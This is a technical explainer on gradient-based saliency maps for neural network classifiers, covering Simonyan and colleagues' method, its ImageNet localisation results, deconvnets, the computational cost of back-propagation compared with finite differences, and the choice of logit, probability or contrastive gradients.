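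Classifiers of the time usually averaged their predictions over ten sub-images of each photograph. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a version that uses crops of the four corners and the centre, each with its mirror image. Simonyan and colleagues likewise computed a saliency map for each of ten cropped and reflected sub-images and averaged the maps. Because each map leaves out the signs of the derivatives, +0.05 in one crop and −0.05 in another average to 0.05 instead of cancelling.

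Simonyan and colleagues also describe the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the class score most, and they expected those pixels to lie on the object. The mathematics does not guarantee that they will. If a network relied on blue sky to recognise aeroplanes, the largest derivatives could well be in the sky.

### The argument for logits

The paper contains an argument for using logits instead of softmax probabilities, but it belongs to a separate method for visualising a whole class. That method starts from a blank image and adjusts its pixels step by step to find an image with a high logit:

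$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

The second term penalises extreme pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The result is an artificial picture of what the network associates with a class, such as dalmatians, and is not based on any particular photograph. Computing it requires a new gradient at every step.

Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit because a class's probability can rise when the scores of other classes fall, even if its own score stays the same. If two classes have logits of 5 and 4, the first has a probability of 0.73. Lowering the second logit to 1 raises that probability to 0.98. When Simonyan and colleagues optimised the probability instead, the pictures were "not visually prominent".

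The saliency map is also the gradient of a logit, since it uses the same $S_c$. Simonyan and colleagues give no separate argument for using the logit here, and they don't compare maps made from logits with maps made from probabilities. Their earlier reason applies only in part, because evidence against a rival class can help explain why the network preferred class $c$.

### Finding objects without training on boxes

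Most of the maps in the paper are for visual inspection and were computed for randomly selected test images. The one quantitative test was the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. For each photograph, a team submitted five guesses, each consisting of a class and a box around the object. A guess was correct if the class was right and the overlap between its box and a box drawn by a person was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five guesses failed.

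A saliency map alone gives poor bounding boxes, because it may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used the map as the starting point for GraphCut, a standard algorithm that divides an image into foreground and background by colour. They took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency scores as examples of foreground colours, and the 30% with the lowest scores as examples of background colours.

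GraphCut then assigned every pixel to the foreground or the background, so the foreground could spread from the dog's face to fur of a similar colour. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest connected piece of foreground and drew a box around it. They repeated this for each of the five highest-scoring classes.

The top-5 error was 46.4%. The winner, a New York University network called OverFeat, had an error of 29.9%, but it was trained on boxes drawn on the training images, while the Oxford network was trained with only class labels. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) list no other team in the task. Simonyan and colleagues note that they beat their own 2012 entry, which was trained on boxes and had an error of 50.0% on the same data.

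This last comparison overstates how well the saliency maps locate objects, because a correct guess needs the right class as well as a good box, and the group's classifier had improved greatly in the meantime. Dividing the success rate in localisation by the success rate in classification gives a rough measure of the boxes alone. The table shows this ratio for the official 2013 results and for those that ImageNet (2012) published a year earlier, assuming that each team guessed the same classes in both tasks.

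| Entry | Trained on boxes | Classification error | Localisation error | Good box, if the class was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2012 | yes | 27.0% | 50.0% | 68% |
| Toronto, 2012 | yes | 16.4% | 34.2% | 79% |
| Oxford, 2013 (saliency maps) | no | 17.7% | 46.4% | 65% |
| OverFeat, 2013 | yes | 15.7% | 29.9% | 83% |

By this measure, the boxes from saliency maps were slightly worse than those of the group's old detector, and the whole improvement came from better classification. The result is still remarkable for a network trained without bounding boxes. When the network classified an image correctly, its gradients led to an acceptable box about two-thirds of the time.

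It is harder to judge how much of this result is due to the gradient. The GraphCut segmentation contributes a good deal, and objects in photographs tend to be near the middle. Simonyan and colleagues report no results for the maps without the segmentation, or for a box of fixed size at the centre of every image.

The test establishes that the map usually helps to find the object. It doesn't establish that the map shows the network's reason for its answer, because the standard of comparison is a person's view of where the object is. If a network recognised speedboats by the water around them, a faithful explanation would highlight the water, produce a box in the wrong place and fail the test. A map that traced the outline of the most prominent object would pass, even if it had no connection with the network.

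Even when a network relies on the object, a correct box may not show which part of the object matters to the prediction. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion experiments, the probability of the correct class for a picture of a car depended most on the wheel. A box around the whole car would count as a success whether the network relied on the wheel, the windows or the lettering on the door.

A box drawn around a car shows where the car is, but not which of its parts make it recognisable. Baehrens and colleagues used a more suitable standard in their mutation experiment, because they checked the scores against known causes of mutations.

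### Deconvolutional networks

Zeiler and Fergus had a different way of sending a signal from a network back to the pixels. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, shows what pattern in an image activated a particular unit. It sets all other activations in that unit's layer to zero and works backwards through the network, undoing each operation in turn:

1. **Pooling.** During the forward pass, the program records where each maximum was. On the way back, it returns the signal to that position.
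2. **ReLU.** It sets negative values in the returning signal to zero, since the activations it wants to reconstruct are never negative.
3. **Convolution.** It applies the same filters again, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Simonyan and colleagues compared these steps with an ordinary backward pass. The gradient of a convolution is itself a convolution with the flipped filter, so that step is identical. Pooling is identical too, because only the largest value in a region affects the output and the whole derivative goes to its position. The only difference is in the treatment of ReLU. Let $x$ be the sum that entered a unit during the forward pass and $R$ the signal that reaches the unit on the way back. The two methods pass on

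$$\text{gradient:}\;\; R \cdot \mathbf{1}[x > 0] \qquad\qquad \text{deconvnet:}\;\; R \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A backward pass blocks the signal where the unit was off. A deconvnet blocks it where the signal itself is negative.

The difference looks small but can reverse an explanation. In the network with two hidden units from the first section, the output is $2h_1 + 5h_2$, so signals of 2 and 5 arrive at the hidden units. At the input $(2, 1)$ the second unit is off. The backward pass blocks the 5, which leads to the gradient $(4, -2)$. The deconvnet rule lets both signals through because both are positive:

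$$2 \times (2, -1) + 5 \times (-1, 3) = (-1, 13)$$

According to this result, $x_2$ matters most and pushes the output up. In fact, raising $x_2$ slightly lowers the output.

The deconvnet rule also gives $(-1, 13)$ for every other input to this network, because it doesn't use the forward activations. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) likewise points out that in networks without pooling layers, a deconvnet can show only typical features and can't explain the individual image. In a network with pooling, the recorded positions of the maxima supply the information about the image. The deconvnet rule also discards negative evidence at every ReLU.

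Simonyan and colleagues call their approach a generalisation of the deconvnet because it can take the gradient of any unit, including a class logit in the last layer, whereas Zeiler and Fergus reconstructed features of convolutional layers. This slightly overstates the relationship, since a generalisation should give the same answer as the original where both apply, and these two methods give different answers because they handle ReLUs differently.

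*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) combined the two rules. In guided backpropagation, a signal passes through a ReLU only if the unit was on and the signal is positive. The paper notes that neither guided backpropagation nor the deconvnet computes a true gradient, so neither is sensitivity analysis in the sense used here. Both can produce sharper pictures, but sharpness is a poor guide to how well a picture explains a prediction. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) analyzed a small convolutional network and found that guided backpropagation, and a deconvnet with max-pooling, essentially recover the input image.

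### The same derivative as in 2010

Simonyan and colleagues acknowledge that Baehrens and colleagues had already used a similar technique. Both groups differentiate a classifier's output at the case to be explained. The 2010 explanation vectors of Baehrens and colleagues are signed gradients of a probability, while a saliency map shows the magnitudes of the gradient of a logit.

A more practical difference is that the chain rule gives the derivative of a neural network directly, so there is no need for the Parzen-window approximation of 2010 or for comparisons with stored training examples.

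For ImageNet, this determines whether a method is practical. With 1.2 million training images of 224 × 224 pixels, computing the distances for a single Parzen explanation would take about 180 billion multiply-adds. The matrix for a full Gaussian process would have 1.44 trillion entries and fill about 11.5 terabytes. The Parzen imitation would also have to estimate slopes in 150,528 dimensions, and it had already done badly on book reviews with far fewer features.

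The direct derivative is also computed from the network itself, so two networks that give every image the same label can still have quite different saliency maps. This is impossible with the Parzen imitation.

### "Extremely quick"

Simonyan and colleagues call the computation of a map for a single class "extremely quick, since it only requires a single back-propagation pass", but they give no running times. The claim applies to one map of one sub-image. They repeat the phrase about a single pass in the caption to their example maps, although according to the text each of those maps is an average over ten sub-images and so takes ten gradients.

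The localisation entry needed a map for each of five classes. If Simonyan and colleagues averaged over ten sub-images for each map, each photograph took 50 backward passes, plus five runs of GraphCut.

They were comparing this with detectors like their own from the year before, which slid a window across the image to look for one class at a time. In their slides on that entry, *OXFORD_VGG @ ILSVRC 2012*, Simonyan, Aytar and colleagues (2012) calculated that searching 100,000 test images for 1,000 classes would take 100 million sliding-window runs. They considered this too slow, so they used an image classifier to pick the 5,000 most promising images for each class and ran the detector only on those. That still took 5 million runs, an average of 50 per image.

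The match with the 50 backward passes is a coincidence. The two figures count different operations, so they don't establish which entry processed a photograph faster. It is much clearer that the saliency maps saved preparation, because they required no training beyond that of the classifier, which the group had already built for the classification task. For the 2012 entry, the group trained a separate detector for each of the 1,000 classes. Only about 42% of the training images had boxes, so the group used the first detectors to find more examples in the rest.

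## Computing the gradient, and what one explanation costs

Simonyan and colleagues measured how much computation a saliency map takes by counting back-propagation passes. The arithmetic in a pass is easiest to count on a network small enough to work through by hand, and the same counting method applies to large networks.

### A gradient by hand

This network resembles the one in the first section, with different weights:

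$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1 + 2x_2 - 4), \qquad S = 3h_1 + 5h_2$$

At the input $(2, 1)$, the sum in the first hidden unit is $2 - 1 = 1$, so $h_1 = 1$. The sum in the second is $1 + 2 - 4 = -1$, so $h_2 = 0$. The output is $S = 3$. During this calculation, called the forward pass, the program records which units were on.

The backward pass starts at the output, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works towards the input:

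1. Multiplying by the output weights gives 3 for $h_1$ and 5 for $h_2$.
2. Multiplying by the slopes of the ReLUs, which are 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, leaves 3 and 0.
3. Multiplying by the hidden layer's weights and adding up for each feature gives $3 \times 1 + 0 \times 0.5 = 3$ for $x_1$ and $3 \times (-1) + 0 \times 2 = -3$ for $x_2$.

The input gradient is $(3, -3)$. Each of the six weights is multiplied once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, so the whole computation takes twelve multiplications.

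Finite differences reach the same answer without a backward pass. One raises a single feature by a small step $h$, runs the network again and divides the change in the output by the step:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{S(x + h e_i) - S(x)}{h}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for feature $i$ and 0 for every other feature. With $h = 0.01$, the output is 3.03 at $(2.01, 1)$ and 2.97 at $(2, 1.01)$, which gives derivatives of 3 and −3. This takes three forward passes, one for the original input and one for each feature, or eighteen multiplications.

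The estimates are exact because the output is linear around $(2, 1)$. As $x_2$ rises, the output stays linear only up to 1.5, where the second hidden unit switches on. At $x_2 = 1.6$ the gradient predicts an output of $3 - 3 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, but the second unit adds $5 \times 0.2 = 1$, so the output is 2.2. A finite difference with a large step is wrong for the same reason. Raising $x_2$ by a whole unit raises $S$ from 3 to 5, so the estimated derivative is +2 instead of −3.

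### What a backward pass costs

Take a dense layer, in which every unit receives every input. With $d_0$ inputs and $d_1$ units, its weights form a matrix $M$ with $d_1$ rows and $d_0$ columns. The forward pass computes $z = Mx$, at a cost of $d_0 d_1$ multiply-adds. On the way back, the layer receives a list $\delta$ with one derivative per unit and turns it into one derivative per input:

$$\nabla_x = M^{\top} \delta$$

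This takes $d_0 d_1$ multiply-adds again. Training also needs the derivative with respect to each weight, $\delta x^{\top}$, which takes another $d_0 d_1$. *Exploiting Low-Dimensional Manifold of Features for Few-Shot Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) gives all three counts. The biases and the slopes of the activation functions add only about $d_1$ operations each.

Computing an explanation doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't require their gradients. It therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes, while a training step on the same input takes about as much as three. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units, that is 34 million multiply-adds instead of 50 million. But software set up for training usually computes the weight gradients too, unless the user turns them off.

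Convolutional layers follow the same pattern, because their input gradient is also a convolution. According to *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020), their backward pass in training takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Epoch AI, a research institute, also puts the usual training ratio near 2:1, but gives 1:1 for the first layer, where training doesn't need the input gradient because there are no earlier weights to update. An explanation needs that input gradient but not the weight gradient, so its ratio in the first layer is also 1:1.

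Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need somewhat more compute. Their attention mechanism multiplies activations by other activations as well as by fixed weights. Both factors depend on the input, so the backward pass has to compute two products for each of these products in the forward pass. *The dark side of the forces* (2024) estimates that a transformer's backward pass takes as much compute as one to two forward passes when the weight gradients aren't needed, so explaining one output takes two to three in total, including the forward pass itself. The paper is about networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms. Simulations that use these networks compute an input gradient at every step, because the forces on the atoms follow from the gradient of the energy with respect to their positions.

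### The cheap gradient principle

The number of features affects these counts only through the size of the network. The same holds far beyond neural networks. Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved it for every function that one can build from additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions:

$$L\left(f, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}\right) \le 4\,L(f)$$

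Here $L$ is the smallest number of operations needed for the computation. The left side is the count for the function and all $n$ of its derivatives together, yet $n$ does not appear on the right. The factor falls to 3 if we count only multiplications and divisions in which both quantities depend on the inputs.

Their more detailed count explains the figures for networks. Suppose a program uses $A$ additions or subtractions, $C$ multiplications by constants and $M$ other multiplications or divisions. Computing the function and its gradient together then takes at most $2A + M$ additions or subtractions, $2C$ multiplications by constants and $3M$ other multiplications or divisions. The weights of a trained network are constants, so dense and convolutional layers contain only the first two kinds of operation, and the factor is 2. In attention, each multiply-add consists of one addition and one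 multiplication of the third kind. These two operations become six, so the factor is 3, the upper end of the estimate for transformers.

Kakade, in *Auto-Differentiation and Computation Graphs*, his lecture notes for a machine learning course, gives a short proof. A program computes a series of intermediate values $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and each $z_t$ can affect the output only through the values computed directly from it, its children. The chain rule then gives

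$$\frac{dS}{dz_t} = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{children of } t} \frac{dS}{dz_c}\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial z_t}$$

If the program works backwards, it already has $dS/dz_c$ for every child by the time it reaches $z_t$. Each local derivative $\partial z_c/\partial z_t$ appears in exactly one of these sums, so the total number of terms equals the number of connections in the original computation.

A product $z = uv$ shows where the constant comes from. The forward pass takes one multiplication. The backward pass multiplies the derivative with respect to $z$ by $v$ to get the contribution for $u$, multiplies it by $u$ to get the contribution for $v$, and adds each to a running total. That makes five operations, and Kakade and several others quote the theorem with a factor of 5. Baur and Strassen get 4 because the first contribution to each total needs no addition.

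The running totals keep the computation small by letting a backward pass use each connection only once. An alternative is to multiply the derivatives along every path from a feature to the output and add up the products. With three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, a billion paths lead from each feature to the output, but there are only two million connections between the hidden layers.

The theorem requires the function to have a single output, because several outputs can each need their own backward pass. It also requires each elementary operation to have a derivative that takes about as long to compute as the operation itself. Finally, the backward pass must have access to the intermediate values from the forward pass, and storing them takes memory.

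Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, calls this result the cheap gradient principle. "Reverse mode" is the general name for the backward procedure, and back-propagation is the version for neural networks. Researchers in several fields discovered it independently. Seppo Linnainmaa had the idea in 1970 and used it to estimate how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself.

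### At the kink of a ReLU

Baur and Strassen's theorem doesn't cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero and no derivative there. Software assigns a slope at that point, usually 0. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* that, for a program made of arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and ReLUs, computing the function and its back-propagated gradient together still takes at most five times as many operations as computing the function alone, however many inputs it has. They count every elementary operation as one, but the factor of 5 also holds under many other weightings, and for programs with max-pooling or absolute values.

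At a kink, though, back-propagation may return a value that is not a derivative. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ everywhere, so its slope is 1, but back-propagation gives 0 at $x = 0$ because it takes the slope of each ReLU there to be 0. Bolte and colleagues use a broader notion, the conservative gradient, which includes such results and agrees with the ordinary gradient at almost every input.

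In the small network, the point $(2, 1.5)$ lies on the kink of the second hidden unit. As $x_2$ rises, the output falls at a rate of 3 up to this point and then climbs at a rate of 7. Back-propagation gives −3 for $x_2$. A finite difference with a forward step of 0.01 gives 7, and one that steps in both directions gives 2. All three calculations are correct, and they differ because the output has no derivative with respect to $x_2$ at this point.

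Checking whether an input has this problem can take far more computation than computing the gradient. Bolte and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU program is differentiable at a given point is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large program. This rarely matters for explanations, because hardly any real input lies exactly on a kink. An input of all zeros is an exception if the network has no biases. Every sum in the network is then zero, so with the usual choice of slope at the kink, the whole gradient is zero too.

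### One feature at a time

For two features, finite differences took only 1.5 times as much arithmetic as the gradient, but the number of forward passes grows with the number of features. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 features, so finite differences need 150,529 forward passes, about 75,000 times as much arithmetic as one gradient. If a forward pass took 0.01 seconds, the gradient would take 0.02 seconds and finite differences would take 25 minutes. Processing the altered copies of the photograph in batches shortens the wait without reducing the arithmetic.

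Forward-mode differentiation avoids the step size but not the number of runs. It attaches to every number in the program its derivative with respect to one chosen feature. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, describe these pairs as dual numbers, $v + \dot v \varepsilon$, with the rule that $\varepsilon^2 = 0$. To find the derivative for $x_1$ in the small network, one starts from $2 + \varepsilon$ and 1:

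- The sum in the first hidden unit is $1 + \varepsilon$, which ReLU leaves unchanged.
- The sum in the second is $-1 + 0.5\varepsilon$, which ReLU sets to zero.
- The output is $3 + 3\varepsilon$, so the derivative is 3.

Every derivative in this run is with respect to $x_1$, so $x_2$ needs a separate run, which starts from 2 and $1 + \varepsilon$ and ends in $3 - 3\varepsilon$. A backward pass computes derivatives of the output, which is the same for every feature, so one pass covers all the features.

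Each forward-mode run multiplies the derivatives by the same weights as an ordinary forward pass. Even if the program computes the activations once and reuses them, the photograph's gradient takes as much computation as about 150,529 forward passes. For programs in general, *Automatic Differentiation in ROOT* (2020), a paper about a data analysis system, reports that a single forward-mode run takes less than three times as much computation as evaluating the function, and that the whole gradient in reverse mode takes no more than four times as much.

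Baydin and colleagues timed all three approaches on a formula from thermodynamics for the free energy of a mixed fluid. The table gives the time to compute the gradient as a multiple of the time to evaluate the formula with the same number of variables.

| Variables | Finite differences | Forward mode | Reverse mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 22 | 17.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 28.6 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

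The values in the first two columns grow, but more slowly than the number of variables. Reverse mode still takes about twice as long as the formula, well within the general limit of six times that Baydin and colleagues cite.

Perturbation methods also need a separate run of the network for each change. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplest version, which replaces one feature at a time with zero and records the change in the output. Covering the photograph with grey patches of 16 × 16 pixels takes far fewer runs, since 196 patches are enough. But the paper shows that patch size affects the result. In its example image, the scores concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were larger. A coarser grid therefore takes less computation but measures something somewhat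 different.

Sobol indices need many more runs. A common scheme draws two random sets of $R$ inputs each. For every feature, it then builds another set by copying the first and replacing that feature's values with those from the second. With $d$ features, this takes $R(d + 2)$ runs. For $R = 1{,}000$, a model with 20 inputs needs 22,000 runs, which is practical if the model is fast. The photograph needs about 150 million runs, which would take more than two weeks at a hundredth of a second each. Even those runs would not explain one particular photograph. To explain one, an analyst could vary which patches are hidden, but with 196 patches this still takes 198,000 runs.

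For the photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the costs compare as follows:

| Computation | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Gradient by back-propagation | about 2 |
| Covering 196 patches in turn | 197 |
| Finite differences | 150,529 |
| Forward mode | about 150,529 |
| Finite differences in both directions | 301,056 |
| Sobol indices, with $R = 1{,}000$ | about 150 million |

### Where the reputation for slowness comes from

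*Reduction of Computation Complexity of Neural Network Sensitivity Analysis* (Zhao, Hamilton and Story, 2016), a patent owned by the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), describes in detail why sensitivity analysis can be slow. It divides sensitivity analysis into a "direct" method, which takes partial derivatives with the inputs set to their averages, and "indirect" methods, which change each input, score the record again and combine the changes over all records. The criticism about speed applies to the indirect methods, which need $NJ$ scorings for $N$ inputs and $J$ records. Each scoring takes time roughly proportional to $N$, so the total time grows as $N^2 J$.

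Their remedy is to store the sum in each unit of the first hidden layer. When input $k$ changes by $\Delta x_k$, the program adds $w_{ik}\,\Delta x_k$ to the stored sum of unit $i$ instead of computing all $N$ products again. The total computation then grows only as $NJ$. The shortcut works only in the first layer, because any change there alters all the inputs of the next one. That is enough for the networks Zhao and colleagues consider, which usually have a single hidden layer of no more than a hundred units. In their example, with over a thousand inputs and about two million records, the running time fell from half a day to about two hours. Zhao, Hamilton and Story (2021) repeat the argument and figures in a follow-up patent.

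Back-propagation achieves the same growth rate without a special shortcut. For a network with $N$ inputs, one hidden layer of $H$ units and one output, a gradient takes about $2NH$ multiply-adds per record. The patented procedure takes about $3NH$, made up of $NH$ for the original sums and $2H$ for each of the $N$ changes. It also evaluates the activation function about $NH$ times, compared with $H$ times for the gradient, which may be one reason the running time didn't fall further. The original half-day run involved about two billion scorings. Two million gradients require about as much computation as four million scorings, so at the same speed they would have taken under two minutes.

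The two approaches measure slightly different things. The patent mentions changes of 20%, or of one standard deviation, and a change that large can move a score past a threshold that a derivative can't detect. An analyst who wants to know the effect of a 20% cut in income therefore has good reason to run the model again, despite the extra computation.

Ancona and colleagues distinguish the two families of methods in the same way. They write that perturbation can take "up to hours for a single image", citing a 2017 paper by Zintgraf and colleagues, whereas methods based on back-propagation need one forward and one backward pass, or occasionally several. The number of passes does not depend on the number of features. But they note that the faster methods' scores are hard to relate directly to a change in the output.

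Some writers call derivatives slow to compute. Pizarroso and colleagues were describing derivatives computed over a whole data set, while others may assume that each feature needs its own run. Griewank quotes the mathematician Phil Wolfe, who in 1982 called it a "common misconception" that computing a function of $n$ variables together with its gradient takes about $n + 1$ times as much work as computing the function alone. Wolfe wrote that this is true only of methods such as finite differences, and that with care the ratio is usually 1.5. His ratio is lower than the factor of 2 for a dense network because many of the functions he had in mind share much of their computation with their derivatives.

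Most complaints that sensitivity analysis takes too much computation concern procedures that change the inputs and rerun the model. The gradient method is also called sensitivity analysis, so it is easy to apply these complaints to it by mistake. For a single output of a single input, doing so overstates the computation the gradient needs by a factor that grows with the number of features.

The difference hardly matters when a model has few inputs. A loan model with 20 inputs needs 21 runs for finite differences, which is about ten times as much computation as a gradient, but both finish almost at once. Finite differences also work when an outside company supplies only the model's scores, not its weights. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends them for such black-box functions with few inputs and for testing whether a program computes its gradients correctly.

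### Errors in practice

The result of a finite difference depends on the size of the step. A step that is too large causes truncation error, because the function curves within it. For $f = x^3$ at $x = 1$, where the derivative is 3, a step of 0.1 gives 3.31. The central difference, which compares a step up with a step down, does much better:

$$\frac{f(x + h) - f(x - h)}{2h}$$

The central difference gives 3.01. Its error shrinks with the square of the step, while the one-sided version's error shrinks only in proportion to the step. However, it needs two runs per feature, instead of one run per feature plus a single run shared by all features.

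A step that is too small causes rounding error. Neural networks often use single-precision numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. In the small network at $(2, 1)$, a step of $10^{-6}$ in $x_1$ gives an estimate of 2.86 instead of 3, because single precision can't represent 2.000001 exactly. With a step of $10^{-7}$, the computer rounds $x_1$ back to 2, so both runs return the same output and the estimate is zero, even though $x_1$ has one of the two largest derivatives in the network. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) notes that the best step size depends on the problem.

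Back-propagation has no step size, and its results are accurate to about the precision of the arithmetic. It can still return the wrong gradient if the code has a bug, and finite differences offer a quick test. One can move the whole input a small step both ways along a random direction $r$ and compare the central difference with $\nabla f(x) \cdot r$. The central difference takes two forward passes, whatever the number of features. If the two values disagree, the cause may be a bug, a poor choice of step or a kink between the two points, and trying a few other steps and directions usually shows which.

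A common mistake is to leave the network in training mode, in which some layers behave differently. Dropout, the best-known example, sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the others to compensate. Suppose the small network applied dropout to its hidden units, keeping each with a probability of one half and doubling those it keeps. At $(2, 1)$ the gradient would be $(6, -6)$ half of the time and $(0, 0)$ the other half, but never the correct answer, $(3, -3)$, which is the average of the two. Running the same explanation twice often reveals the problem, as does a finite-difference test. If dropout removes the first unit in one run of the test and keeps it in the other, a step of 0.01 in each direction can produce a "derivative" of about 300.

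Errors from batch normalisation are harder to catch. In training mode, the layer rescales each activation using the average and spread of the current batch, so the explanation for one loan applicant depends on which other applicants are in the batch. Repeated runs on the same batch give the same result, and a finite-difference test on that batch will agree with it because both calculations contain the same error. Switching the network to evaluation mode before the forward pass solves both problems, because it turns off dropout and makes batch normalisation use fixed averages saved during training.

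## Turning the gradient into a score for each feature

A backward pass returns one signed number per feature. To turn these numbers into an explanation, an analyst has to choose which output to differentiate, how to convert derivatives into scores, how to combine features that belong together, and which units to use. These choices add little computation, because the forward and backward passes account for nearly all of it, but they can change which feature scores highest.

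### Logit or probability

Let $S_k$ be the logit of class $k$ and $P_k$ its probability. Differentiating the softmax function gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial S_k} = P_c\,(\mathbf{1}[k = c] - P_k)$$

so a class's probability rises with its own logit and falls when any other logit rises. Multiplying by the slope of each logit and adding up gives the gradient of the probability:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

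Lerma and Lucas use this formula to compare the two outputs in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023). The bracket subtracts the average slope of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities, so the gradient of the probability depends on the competing classes, unlike the gradient of the logit.

With two classes, the formula reduces to $P_1 P_2$ times the difference between the slopes of the two logits. If the logits are 8 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.9997 and the factor $P_1 P_2$ is about 0.0003. A feature that widens the gap between the logits at a rate of 3 has a derivative of only 0.001.

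The factor $P(1-P)$ is the same for every feature, so it doesn't change the ranking within one explanation. But when explanations are averaged over many inputs, the uncertain predictions dominate the average. Rounding can also cause problems, because once the logits differ by more than about 17, single precision stores the larger probability as exactly 1 and $P(1-P)$ becomes zero.

The gradient of a logit doesn't contain this factor, so *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) recommends explaining logits.

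Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit therefore changes every logit's gradient without changing any probability, which is an argument against using logits.

Suppose that the output $S$ of the network in the previous section is the logit of one class, and that a second class always has a logit of 0. At $(2, 1)$, the gradient of the first logit is $(3, -3)$. Adding $10x_2$ to both logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged for every input, but changes this gradient to $(3, 7)$. Increasing $x_2$ used to lower the first logit, and now raises it more than increasing $x_1$ does. The gradient of the first class's probability is about $(0.14, -0.14)$ in both networks.

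Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own". But nobody adds such a function on purpose, and they acknowledge that the logit gradients of ordinary networks have a clear structure. They hypothesize that a logit also reflects how typical an image is of its class. If they are right, a logit gradient partly shows what would make the image a more typical dog, which may not be what made the network choose "dog" over "wolf".

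The problem doesn't arise for a model with two possible answers and a single logit, such as a typical loan model. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows that explaining this logit is equivalent to explaining the difference between two softmax logits, so the explanation already compares the two answers.

### Comparing with a rival class

For a classifier with many classes, one can make the same comparison by taking the gradient of $S_a - S_b$, the logit of the predicted class minus that of a rival. Anything added to both logits cancels. The difference also equals $\log(P_a/P_b)$, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the prediction becomes more confident. Computing this gradient takes one backward pass, starting from the difference instead of a single logit.

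A hypothetical classifier gives an animal probabilities of 0.60 for dog, 0.39 for wolf and 0.01 for cat. More fur raises the dog and wolf logits at a rate of 5 each. A more visible collar raises the dog logit at a rate of 1 and lowers the wolf logit at the same rate. Neither feature affects the cat logit.

| Output to differentiate | Fur | Collar |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of dog | 5 | 1 |
| Logit of dog minus logit of wolf | 0 | 2 |
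| Probability of dog | 0.03 | 0.47 |

Fur has the highest score for the logit because it is strong evidence for a dog, but it is equally strong evidence for a wolf, so the collar has the highest score for the other two outputs.

The difference requires a choice of rival, usually the class with the second-highest logit. Wang and Wang avoid the choice by subtracting the average gradient of all the other classes, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient of the probability contains the same expression:

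$$\nabla P_c = P_c(1 - P_c)\left(\nabla S_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{P_k}{1 - P_c}\,\nabla S_k\right)$$

The bracket is the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\big(P_c/(1-P_c)\big)$. It ranks features exactly as the gradient of the probability does, but without the factor that shrinks. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses log-odds to trace a language model's outputs to its training data, and proves that the slopes of the log-odds with respect to the logits stay well away from zero however confident the model is. The input gradient can still vanish if units in earlier layers are inactive.

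Even with 1,000 classes, a single backward pass from the log-odds computes the whole combination in the bracket, without computing 1,000 separate gradients. This takes about as much computation as the gradient of one logit.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments on nine image classifiers. They changed each pixel by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the sign of its score. Using the logit gradient for the scores raised the logit, while using either the weighted contrast or the difference from the runner-up raised the probability of the correct class and the accuracy. This is expected mathematically, because each gradient points in the direction that raises its own output, and it doesn't show which one explains the prediction better.

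A second experiment used a network that distinguishes 200 species of birds. Eriksson and colleagues made maps with Grad-CAM, a related method that uses gradients at a late layer of the network. The maps for the logits of the two most likely species looked much alike. Subtracting the average of all the other species changed the maps very little, while subtracting the runner-up changed them a lot. This suggests that similar species share much of their evidence, but that little is shared by all 200 logits. The shift that Srinivas and Fleuret describe may therefore be small in practice, and evidence shared with a similar species may be a bigger problem.

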